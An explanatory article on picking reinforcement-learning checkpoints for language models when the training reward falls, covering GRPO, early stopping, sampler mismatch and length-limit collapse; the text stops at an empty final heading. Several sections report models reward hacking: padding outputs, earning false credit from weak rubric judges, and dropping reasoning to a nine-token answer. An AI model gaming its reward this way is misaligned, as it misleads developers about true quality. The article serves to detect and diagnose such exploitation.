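# Choosing a checkpoint before the training reward falls: early stopping and reward exploitation in reinforcement learning

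## What it means to report a checkpoint from before the reward falls

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text to make a model better at mathematics, programming, web search or conversation. A run can take from a few dozen steps to many thousands, and the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. At the end, the developer must pick one checkpoint to release or to report in a paper.

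The last checkpoint of a training run can be a bad choice. The training reward, which is the average score the model earns during training, may climb for most of a run and then drop, sometimes within a few steps. Researchers who see this often go back to a checkpoint from before the drop, partly because the later model may no longer work and partly because they hope to avoid a model that has learned to collect reward without doing the task.

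### The training loop and its three curves

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) sets out its central formula. For one prompt the model writes a group of outputs, and each output *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each output:

advantage of output *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

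Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing outputs within a group.

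In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, with 128 questions per step and eight answers to each, or 1,024 outputs per update. They used at most 2,560 questions, or 20 steps, and saved a checkpoint every five steps. On a word puzzle where the reward tended to jump more suddenly, they saved one every two steps. The interval matters because researchers can only go back to a model that was saved.

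A program may score a final answer by comparing it with a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences between outputs may score a chat reply, or a second language model may act as judge. Any of these scores can differ from true quality, meaning how well the model does the task its designers want done, so the literature calls them proxy rewards. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately created such a difference. Half of their questions included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and on those questions they rewarded the hinted answer. A model that learned to follow the hints earned more reward and got more questions wrong. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the score in this way, through its errors or gaps, without doing the task any better.

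There are three curves to distinguish. The training reward is the average score of the outputs the model writes during training. The held-out reward is the same score on prompts that training never uses. True quality is the curve people care about, and it must be measured separately, using something such as correct answers, human judgement or a stronger judge that has no part in the training.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, could plot all three curves. They trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. The team also had the correct answers, but in these runs used them only to measure accuracy. Developers usually train against a judge because no such answers exist, so they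 can plot only the two reward curves.

### Early stopping, overfitting and overoptimization

Going back to an earlier checkpoint has a long history in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. Error on the training examples tends to keep falling throughout training, while error on held-out examples falls at first and may then rise as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training set. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error. In practice, developers measure that error at regular intervals and end the run once it has failed to improve for a fixed number of measurements. The method works because developers want low error on new examples, which is what held-out error measures.

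Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward breaks that last condition. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes two failures that look alike on a chart. In overfitting, performance improves on the training data and worsens on held-out data by the same measure. In overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but the proxy becomes a worse measure of the goal. For example, a chat model may learn that long, confident replies score well. The model hasn't memorized anything, and its reward on held-out prompts will look fine.

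A held-out reward curve can expose overfitting but can miss overoptimization, because the scoring errors that the model exploits on training prompts are also present on held-out prompts. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, held-out reward from the judge kept rising while held-out accuracy fell. They also trained a comparison model with an answer checker instead of the judge, and its gap between training and held-out reward was much larger. The judge-trained model therefore looked better on the usual test for overfitting, even though it had the worse problem. They do not know why the gaps differ.

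*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a model with rewards from a language-model judge that applied a list of criteria. Held-out reward tracked training reward throughout, and the paper takes this as evidence that the gains were not confined to the training prompts. It separately states that it has no independent measurement of the judge's reliability.

A partial remedy is to score the held-out outputs with something other than the training reward. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This comparison can reveal errors peculiar to one reward model, but it would not reveal errors that both halves of the data share.

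### Three reasons for going back, and what each assumes

The simplest reason to report an earlier checkpoint is that the later model may be too broken for a benchmark to be informative. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained search agents, which are models that answer a question by querying a search engine over several turns. Beyond a certain point, their standard GRPO runs produced mixtures of letters and symbols, and eventually the same word over and over. *Search-R1* (2025), an earlier system of this type, was also unstable under GRPO. Its reward collapsed after many steps, whereas it stayed stable under PPO. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) had already argued that a PPO run should give its best results before it collapses.

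This reason assumes that the reward curve shows the damage when it happens. That is often roughly true, but Wu and colleagues report an exception. One partial version of their method completed a full pass over the training data without collapsing, yet about 7% of its outputs had a perplexity above 50. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and they describe outputs above that level as almost nonsensical. A run can therefore keep a decent reward while a noticeable share of its outputs is already bad. The phrase "before the collapse" is also somewhat vague, because reward often degrades for a while before the final collapse, according to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025). The last checkpoint before the collapse may therefore differ from the last one before any decline.

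Another reason to report an earlier checkpoint is the hope of avoiding exploitation. To deal with overoptimization, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) saved checkpoints, evaluated them every 200 steps on validation data, and kept the one with the best reward score. But exploitation by definition raises the proxy reward, so the checkpoint with the highest reward may be the one that exploits it most. Choosing the peak excludes exploitation only if exploitation starts after the peak or lowers the reward. Neither condition held in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to increase. A rule that waited for the reward to fall would have kept the bad model. The paper notes that stopping on validation accuracy would have avoided the collapse, but adds that this "does not fix the underlying vulnerability". An earlier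 checkpoint is trained with the same flawed scoring and may already exploit it in a milder way.

The reward curve also takes less work to obtain than a proper evaluation. The training loop computes the reward at every step anyway, and the curve needs no labels beyond whatever the reward already uses. A proper evaluation needs a large set of test questions, and a developer has to run it again for every checkpoint in the comparison. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats 500 questions as the minimum for choosing between checkpoints. The guide puts the 95% margin of error at ±16.3 percentage points for a test of 36 questions and ±4.4 points for one of 500, when the model gets about half of them right. Kenton and colleagues point out that where no correct answers exist, one cannot identify the best stopping point at all.

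Using the training reward curve to choose a checkpoint assumes that it ranks checkpoints in roughly the same order as true quality, and there is little evidence that it does. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several selection methods, and one that used training reward found the top checkpoint in only 2 of 12 cases. Taking the last checkpoint did no better. Timing is also a problem, because *What Broke & Why* reports that the training score lags real capability by about 50 to 100 steps, which is a quarter to half of a 200-step run.

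### Rules from published papers

Wu and colleagues give a reproducible rule, based on the training reward, for choosing which checkpoint to report. They find the first step at which the mean reward reaches 98% of its peak for the run. Collapse is the first later step at which the reward drops below 80% of the peak and stays there for five steps in a row. If a run collapses, they report benchmark scores from the latest checkpoint saved before that step; otherwise, they use the final checkpoint. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their standard GRPO baseline collapsed at step 58 of 205, so its published scores come from a checkpoint in roughly the first third of the planned training.

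The paper gives no argument for the rule, but it is presumably meant to exclude models that produce gibberish. If the reward peaks at 0.50, collapse begins below 0.40, so a checkpoint saved at 0.41 on the way down still qualifies even though the model has already got worse. The rule can be applied only in hindsight, because it depends on the peak reward of the entire run.

In a second case, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) explained why they chose an earlier checkpoint. For *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, they trained a very small language model on conversations between children and caregivers, then applied PPO with four rewards. They planned to evaluate every model after one pass over the data, which took 13,750 steps for three of the rewards. One reward was a score from 0 to 5 that another language model gave to each reply. With that reward, they saw a "sharp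 reward decline" before the pass ended, so they used the checkpoint from step 5,000 instead, assuming that the first 5,000 steps "still provide a meaningful degree of fine-tuning before instability occurs".

By the paper's own description, however, this reward had been declining steadily since about step 3,000. The checkpoint comes before the sharp drop but about 2,000 steps into the slow decline. It also wasn't a good model for its purpose. It scored 60.6% on a test of choosing the fitting reply in a dialogue, compared with 64.3% for the model before any reinforcement learning.

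Rules that use evaluation results are easier to find. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, trained agents for online shopping, household tasks and puzzles, and reported an average over ten consecutive checkpoints. The window starts at the final ten. If the success rate of its last checkpoint is more than 2% below the mean of the nine before it, the window moves back by one checkpoint. This repeats until the condition no longer holds or the window reaches the start of the run. Because the rule uses success in evaluation rather than training reward, it does not depend on the proxy as a rule based on the reward curve would. Its stated purpose is to reduce sensitivity to fluctuations between single evaluations.

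The test also detects sudden drops better than slow ones. If success declines by a constant amount at each checkpoint, the last value is five times that amount below the mean of the preceding nine. If 2% means two percentage points, a steady loss of up to 0.4 points per checkpoint passes the test, for a total loss of up to 3.6 points across the window. Ma and colleagues report the single best checkpoint alongside the average, and the two can differ a good deal. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on the shopping task, the best checkpoint succeeded 73.3% of the time, while the window average was 64.0%.

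Other papers simply choose the checkpoint with the highest score on a validation set. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does this for its own method and every baseline, and notes that a baseline that deteriorates later can still appear in the results at its earlier best. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) kept the checkpoint from step 100 of a run that continued to at least step 800, where the success rate on its validation set had fallen to 19%. The paper's stated reason is that online reward alone was not a reliable criterion for choosing a checkpoint.

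In *Autorubric* (2026), the training and held-out scores peaked at about the same time. The average training score rose to 0.825 in the third pass over the data, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. The held-out score peaked at step 25 and was well down by step 45. Five passes took about 49 steps, so step 25 fell in the third pass, and choosing a checkpoint by either score would have given much the same model. The paper reports the step-25 checkpoint and states that this was "not a prespecified early-stopping rule".

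"Early stopping" sometimes means ending a run when the reward levels off, to save computing time rather than to avoid a fall in reward. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, because training beyond roughly 80% of one pass over the data added almost no reward in their experiments.

In both papers that chose a checkpoint by training reward, the runs had become unstable, and neither paper gives exploitation as the reason for its choice. Whether the same choice also protects against exploitation depends on whether the fall in training reward marks the start of exploitation, its result, or something unrelated. Kenton and colleagues mention in a footnote that training reward began to fall about 40% of the way through their run with the answer checker, where there was no judge to exploit, and that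 validation accuracy seemed to have levelled off before then.

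## Finding out why the training reward fell

A fall in the training reward can come from a software fault, a breakdown after long exploitation, stricter scoring or chance. The curve can look similar in all of these cases, but in some of them the checkpoint from just before the fall is already spoiled. To tell them apart, a developer needs other records of the run, such as the length of the outputs, the size of the updates, the separate parts of the reward and a sample of the outputs.

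### Mismatch between the sampling and training software

Most training setups for language models use two programs. A fast one, often vLLM, generates the outputs, and another computes the updates to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both programs hold the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token (a word or piece of a word). In practice, the probabilities differ slightly because the two programs add numbers in different orders. Computers round after each operation, so the order can slightly change the total. Even a single program can give different results for the same text when it processes a different number of outputs at once.

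*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap for each token, with the same weights in both programs:

gap = log(probability in the training program) − log(probability in the sampling program)

The average gap is tiny, but a few tokens have a gap close to 1 in size, so one program gives the token about 2.7 times the probability the other does. In one example, the sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that". The training program's most likely continuation at that point was a colon and a line break, with a probability of about 56%.

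These gaps do harm because the update formula depends on how likely each output was when the model wrote it. GRPO and PPO usually make several small updates from one batch of outputs. After the first update, the weights are no longer the ones that produced the batch, so the algorithms correct each token with a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current weights ÷ probability when the model wrote the token

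The ratio should start at 1 and move away from 1 as the weights change. Once it leaves a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm stops pushing that token's probability any further in the same direction. A developer can take the ratio's denominator from either program, but both options cause problems.

One option, called recomputation, is to have the training program calculate the old probability itself. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, which hides the fact that the sampling program chose the tokens with different probabilities. The formula doesn't correct for this difference. In the zero-mismatch experiment, the resulting error shifted the loss, the quantity that the updates try to lower, more for tokens with a negative advantage than for tokens with a positive one. A lopsided error like this can build up from update to update instead of mostly averaging out over many tokens, as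 a purely random error would.

The other option, called bypass, is to use the sampling program's own probability as the denominator of the ratio. If that program gave a token a probability of 0.54 and the training program gives it 0.20, the ratio starts at 0.37 before any learning has happened. If the output scored badly, the algorithm then skips the token, as if training had already lowered its probability far enough. The updates also improve the model as the training program computes it, and that improvement may not carry over to the sampling program. In the first ten steps of one bypass run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantage called for, compared with none when the software was matched.

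To show that mismatch alone can make the reward fall, the researchers wrote a sampling program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. It uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order, which makes it slower. They then trained pairs of models that differed only in the sampling program, starting with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes one update per batch and so has no ratio that could hide or distort the effect.

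When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, the ordinary run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used as a held-out test, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

The same reward and the same problems produced no fall once the software matched, which is good evidence that the fall was unrelated to exploitation. A checkpoint from around step 280 would have been usable, but it would have scored far below what the matched run later reached, so a developer who simply went back to it would have lost a lot of possible improvement. The experiments are mostly on mathematics, but the GRPO version gave the same result with three seeds and with a model from another family.

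The GRPO runs also show that mismatch alone can make the training reward fall and then recover. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matched run held a reward of about 0.93. The recomputation run's reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, began to fall again after step 1,610 and was near zero after step 1,665. The bypass run's reward fell once, to about 0.4, and did not collapse to zero. When the reward falls twice, "the last checkpoint before the fall" is ambiguous. A developer who noticed only the final collapse would go back to about step 1,600, well after the first decline. The rule used by Wu and colleagues, which flags a reward below 80% of its peak, should catch the earlier fall.

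No single standard metric revealed the problem in every run. In the REINFORCE runs, the loss and the gradient norm, which measures the size of the raw update, became erratic as the reward fell. In the recomputation run, estimates of the KL distance between successive versions of the model stayed flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, and the gradient norm jumped later. In the bypass run, the KL estimates rose but the loss had no comparable spike.

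*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026; short title *What Broke & Why*) describes runs in which entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, tended to change first, then KL distance, and finally reward and evaluation scores. The recomputation failure does not fit this order well, and a developer who waited for KL distance to confirm a problem would have missed its start. A more direct check is to run the same outputs through both programs, with the same weights, and log the average and largest gap.

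Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, logged a similar quantity and found that it grows during training. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch rose at around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm also rose, although one would expect it to shrink as a model fits its training data. They take this increase as a sign that noise made up a growing share of each update. The collapse came somewhat later when they trained on only a quarter of the problems, so seeing the same problems too often probably didn't cause it.

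They also found an earlier warning sign. At about step 100, some 200 steps before the collapse, the average output grew from roughly 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Small errors have more chances to add up in longer outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the update is at most a constant times the square of the output length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow by less.

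Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch down, as did a schedule that started halving the learning rate some time after the jump in length. The usual correction, which reweights outputs by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, did worse. Several versions only delayed the collapse, and only one prevented it. In the zero-mismatch experiment, a combination that limits the weight on single tokens and discards whole outputs with a large total mismatch worked better and stayed close to the matched run.

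Lowering the learning rate is a reasonable way to repair a run, but it doesn't reveal much about why the reward fell. Smaller updates would also slow exploitation, so a run that stops collapsing at a lower learning rate doesn't show that mismatch was the cause. Repeating the run with only the sampling software changed gives much better evidence, though it takes the compute of a second run.

### Outputs that grow until the limit cuts them off

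Every training run sets a maximum output length. If scoring depends on an answer at the end, an output that reaches the limit before giving one gets zero, or whatever the minimum score is, however good the text was up to that point.

A reward that favors length can push a model into this limit. Suppose short outputs get an average reward of 0.60 and long ones get 0.70 because the judge favors detail, while outputs that are cut off get 0. When the limit cuts off only 2% of the long outputs, their average is about 0.69, and training keeps making outputs longer. If the share reaches 30%, the average drops to 0.49, so the added length that used to raise the reward now lowers it. A checkpoint from just before the drop would be a bad choice, because it already pads its outputs, though not enough to hit the limit often.

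A model that isn't exploiting the reward can produce the same log. Hard problems sometimes need long solutions, and the jump in length that Zhang and colleagues saw came with gains in accuracy before the collapse. A developer can distinguish the two cases by reading some of the long outputs and checking whether the extra text helps solve the problem. The developer can also compute the average reward of the finished outputs alone. If that average holds steady while the overall average falls, the length limit probably explains most of the fall. The comparison is imperfect because finished outputs tend to answer easier prompts.

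In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts. Part of the reward gave a full point for a response of between 150 and 400 tokens, and some models padded their responses with line breaks or repeated the same step. The team usually saw reward exploitation early in training, and it could trigger a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered. To deal with this, they gave half the length reward from 100 tokens, so that outputs would grow gradually, and nothing to an output with more than five line breaks in a row.

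When exploitation starts this early, there may be no checkpoint from before it began to return to. The exploitation also may not lower the reward much. Sinha and colleagues remark that the collapsed model technically still maximizes the reward.

Outputs can hit the length limit almost every time even when the training curves look normal. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a small "student" model writes the outputs and a "teacher" model scores each token by the probability the teacher assigns it. These scores work as a reward, though the method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning with a single score for the whole answer. In one setting, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, 99.4% of the trained student's outputs reached the limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's own outputs.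 The training loss and the average advantage still settled down as smoothly as in a successful run.

The curves stayed smooth because this kind of reward doesn't depend on whether an output finishes. Even before training, the teacher gave higher scores to the student's overlong, repetitive outputs, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, compared with 19.6% for the teacher. When Cui and colleagues excluded the cut-off outputs from the updates, average accuracy rose by a further 3.08 percentage points. The share of outputs that reach the length limit is therefore worth logging separately, whether or not the reward changes.

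With ordinary GRPO, a run can get stuck once enough of its outputs hit the length limit. If every output for a prompt is cut off and scores zero, that prompt has no effect on the update, so it can't train the model to give shorter answers. Recovery then depends on the prompts where at least one output still finishes. A rising share of groups with identical scores, together with a reward near its minimum, is a sign that few such prompts remain.

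### Changes in the scoring, and noise

Sometimes the logged reward falls while the model does its task as well as before, or better, often because the reward includes a penalty. Some PPO software subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the score for the outputs rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while the KL distance grows from 1 to 4, with a penalty of 0.05 per unit. The logged reward then falls from 0.55 to 0.45. A reward with several parts can also fall this way. Verma's search agent lost points for making many searches, repeating a query or writing a malformed command, so more searching could lower the total even if the answers improved. Logging each part separately shows which one lowered the total.

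Harder prompts also lower the average reward. Results in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) suggest that the effect can be large. One model in the paper was right on 83.5% of the easiest questions and 69.4% of the hardest. If a developer had given it the easiest questions first and the hardest ones later, the log would have shown a clear fall even though the model hadn't changed.

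Some training software drops the prompts a model always solves, because they produce no advantage, and this can make the logged reward fall while the model improves. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 100 prompts and solves the other 80 half of the time. Its overall success rate is 60%, but the logged rate is 50% because it covers only those 80 prompts. If the model later always solves 50 prompts and solves the other 50 in 40% of attempts, its overall rate rises to 70% while the logged rate falls to 40%.

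The reward can also fall because the scoring procedure changed. A team may retrain its judge halfway through a run, or the reward may depend on an opponent that improves, as in debate training. If the team retrained the judge to recognize a trick that the model had been using, the reward falls because the trick no longer earns a high score, and the checkpoint from before the fall is a model that relied on the trick.

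In most of these cases, the developer can check whether the model got worse by taking a checkpoint from each side of the fall, giving both the same prompts, and scoring both with the same version of the judge and against the same opponent. If the two score about equally, the measure changed and the model did not get worse. If the prompts got harder, the later checkpoint is probably better, and going back to the earlier one discards useful training. If the judge changed, the new judge's scores are the better comparison, because the old judge may still reward the exploit.

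The remaining explanation is chance. Each training step averages the scores for a different and fairly small set of prompts, so the reward goes up and down even if the model doesn't change. If the fall is no bigger than earlier dips, and output lengths and gradient norms are steady, it is probably noise. It should then disappear when the developer tests the checkpoints from before and after the fall on a large fixed set of questions. Verma advises against stopping a run because of a few low steps, and Wu and colleagues guard against this by requiring five low steps in a row.

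Noise affects the choice of checkpoint as well as the decision to stop. A developer who picks the highest point before a dip tends to pick a step whose prompts happened to be easy. That checkpoint is no worse than its neighbors, but its training reward overstates its quality.

### Two runs in which exploitation and the fall came in opposite order

Verma's search agent is a case where exploitation came well before the fall. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered factual questions with the help of a search engine. Its reward was a weighted sum:

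reward = correctness + *a* × grounding − *b* × search cost − *c* × repeated queries − *d* × malformed commands

Correctness measured the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, and grounding measured how well the answer matched the passages the search returned. Because the reward was the sum of its parts, a wrong answer could still earn the grounding reward and avoid every penalty. An agent could score well by searching once and repeating something from the results.

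At step 500, the training score was rising and the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question. This is overoptimization, and the drop in exact matches is consistent with what the reward encouraged, although its exact size is uncertain because Verma's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

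The collapse came at step 1,302, when outputs grew and ran into the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but this delayed the collapse by only about 100 steps, to step 1,416, so the limit wasn't the underlying problem. The guide's timeline lists a collapse at step 1,302, but the surrounding text describes a reward that was still climbing as accuracy fell. These could both be true if the reward rose right up to the collapse. Either way, the figures from step 1,000 show that the exploitation began before the collapse.

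Anyone who followed the usual rule would have gone back to a checkpoint from roughly step 1,300, when the model had already been exploiting its reward for at least 300 steps. The checkpoint from step 500 was clearly better on held-out questions, though nothing in the training reward indicated this.

Verma blames the structure of the reward for both the exploitation and the collapse, and later changed it so that the other parts counted only to the extent that the answer was correct. The guide's follow-up experiments suggest that the two problems are less closely connected. A run with the plain weighted sum did not collapse, although its results were worse and declined. A run rewarded only for correctness did collapse, even though it had no grounding points to collect, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Evidently, this kind of exploitation and a collapse can each happen without the other.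 These are single runs, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to take a steady reward as a sign that training is going well.

Mule and colleagues reversed the order in their experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark, and they wanted it to write out its reasoning before answering. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. Formatting could add or subtract up to 1 point, half for marking off a reasoning section and half for writing "Answer:". The reward did not depend on what the reasoning section contained.

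One version of the model trained directly on this reward with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Towards step 24,000, its outputs became much longer and its reward dropped sharply. The output length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to about its level before step 23,000. The model now wrote only the required markers and its prediction, with no reasoning. Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking.

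They don't explain the drop, but one plausible explanation fits their settings. An output cut off at the 3,600-token limit before its answer could score as low as −4, while a short, correct output scored +4. If three outputs in a group of four were cut off and the fourth was short and correct, the advantages would be about −0.6 for each long output and +1.7 for the short one. A few updates like that would strongly favor brief answers, and the reward did not encourage the model to resume reasoning.

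In this run, a checkpoint from before the fall still wrote out its reasoning, so the usual rule of choosing one from that period would have avoided the nine-token shortcut. The final checkpoint used the shortcut, but comparing only the reward levels before and after the fall would not have revealed it. The change was visible in the output length, which also helps distinguish this kind of recovery from the partial one in the mismatch experiment. If the reward returns but the outputs have a very different length or form, the model has probably found another way to earn it. Reading a few outputs from each side of the dip is usually enough to check.

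Whether the later model is worse depends on what its users need. The version that stopped reasoning predicted 72.7% of the test pairs correctly. A version that first learned from examples of written reasoning, and still reasoned after reinforcement learning, got 71.4%. The shortcut does no harm to users who want only the prediction, but it matters to those who want to know why the model favored one idea, because they need the reasoning, which the reward did not measure.

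Mule and colleagues then tried to prevent the shortcut by adding a penalty for responses under 600 characters and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model began repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. The fall in the original run did coincide with the appearance of one shortcut, but a checkpoint from before a fall may still contain another that appeared without any drop in reward.

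### Causes, signs and the earlier checkpoint

In the table, a checkpoint is "safe" if the cause in that row has not already damaged it. It may still have other faults, which only a test of true quality can reveal.

| Cause of the fall | What the logs and outputs show | Is the checkpoint from before the fall safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between sampling and training software | The gap between the two programs' probabilities grows, often with a rising gradient norm. Training reward and held-out accuracy fall together. A partial recovery is possible. | Usually, if it comes from before the first decline. A rerun with matched software may do much better. |
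| Padding that reaches the length limit | Output length rises, then the share of cut-off outputs. The extra text is filler or repetition. | No. The model was already padding. |
| Useful reasoning that reaches the length limit | Length and cut-offs rise in the same way, but the extra text does real work and finished outputs score as well as before. | Usually. A higher limit may remove the fall. |
| Breakdown after long exploitation | Held-out accuracy starts to fall long before the reward does. | No. An earlier checkpoint with better held-out accuracy is needed. |
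| Move to a new shortcut | The reward dips and recovers, and outputs after the dip have a very different length or form. | Yes for the new shortcut. The model may already use an older one. |
| Penalty included in the logged reward | The total falls while the part for correctness holds steady or rises. | Yes, but going back may gain nothing. |
| Harder prompts or a stronger opponent | Checkpoints from both sides score about the same on fixed prompts against a fixed opponent. | Yes, but the later checkpoint is probably better. |
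| Updated judge | The fall coincides with the update, and older outputs also score lower with the new judge. | Unknown until the new judge, or a better test, has scored it. |
| Sampling noise | The fall is no larger than earlier dips, and it disappears on a large fixed test. | Yes, but it is probably no better than its neighbors. |

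## When exploitation raises the training reward

The training reward falls in every run in the table above. Exploitation often produces no fall, and the reward can keep rising until the developer ends the run. A developer who planned to return to the last checkpoint before the fall would then keep the final checkpoint, which probably exploits the reward more than any earlier one.

Several teams have measured true quality alongside the reward and found runs in which the reward rose while true quality fell. This happened with rewards from a judge marking a checklist, from a vote among the model's own answers, and from a model's assessment of whether a solution was correct.

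### Checklists marked by a weak judge

A medical question rarely has one right answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three even stronger models marked responses against the same rubrics, but its marks did not count toward the reward. On responses the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and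 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

Every 25 steps, the team picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

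If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject 80 of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as genuine if even one panel model agrees with it.

With the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% on the medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on the science prompts. By the end, about two thirds of the medical model's apparent learning was false credit. With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on the medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on the science prompts.

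The panel's own scores levelled off, so the rate probably rose partly because genuine improvements became less frequent. But Mahmoud and colleagues also found more false credits as training went on. These were of much the same kinds throughout, and the most common was credit for a two-part criterion when the response contained only one part.

They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain since the start of training. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

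The training judge's scores did not reflect this peak. In all four runs, they were highest at the final checkpoint or within 25 steps of it, so choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint or waiting for the score to fall would have selected a model from the end of training. The medical and science runs with this model lasted about 475 steps, and the reward might have fallen if training had continued, as it did for Verma's search agent. The loss from stopping too late was also modest, at about 1.5 points out of 100 on HealthBench, and each setting had only one seed.

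The reward was unsafe to maximize even with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the final medical model from the strong-judge run to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared responses without a rubric. They judged the trained model more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewards a response for containing something, and less than 9% rewards it for being correct or leaving something out, so a model can raise its score by saying more. HealthBench has a similar but milder imbalance, so a rising HealthBench score doesn't prove that the answers are better either.

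Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw true quality fall much further. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run scored the model's responses on a separate benchmark. On the hard part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% at about step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Over the last 200 steps, the average reward on the training task was about 98% of the maximum in medicine and 95% in science.

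A constant difference in strictness between two judges can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. But the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the model's style changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the responses, which had become less varied and more like a template.

The two rubric studies are not fully independent, because both come from Scale AI and used the same weak judge and rubrics from the same collection. They are good evidence that exploitation can continue without a fall in reward, but weaker evidence of how common this is with better judges.

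### Votes among the model's own answers

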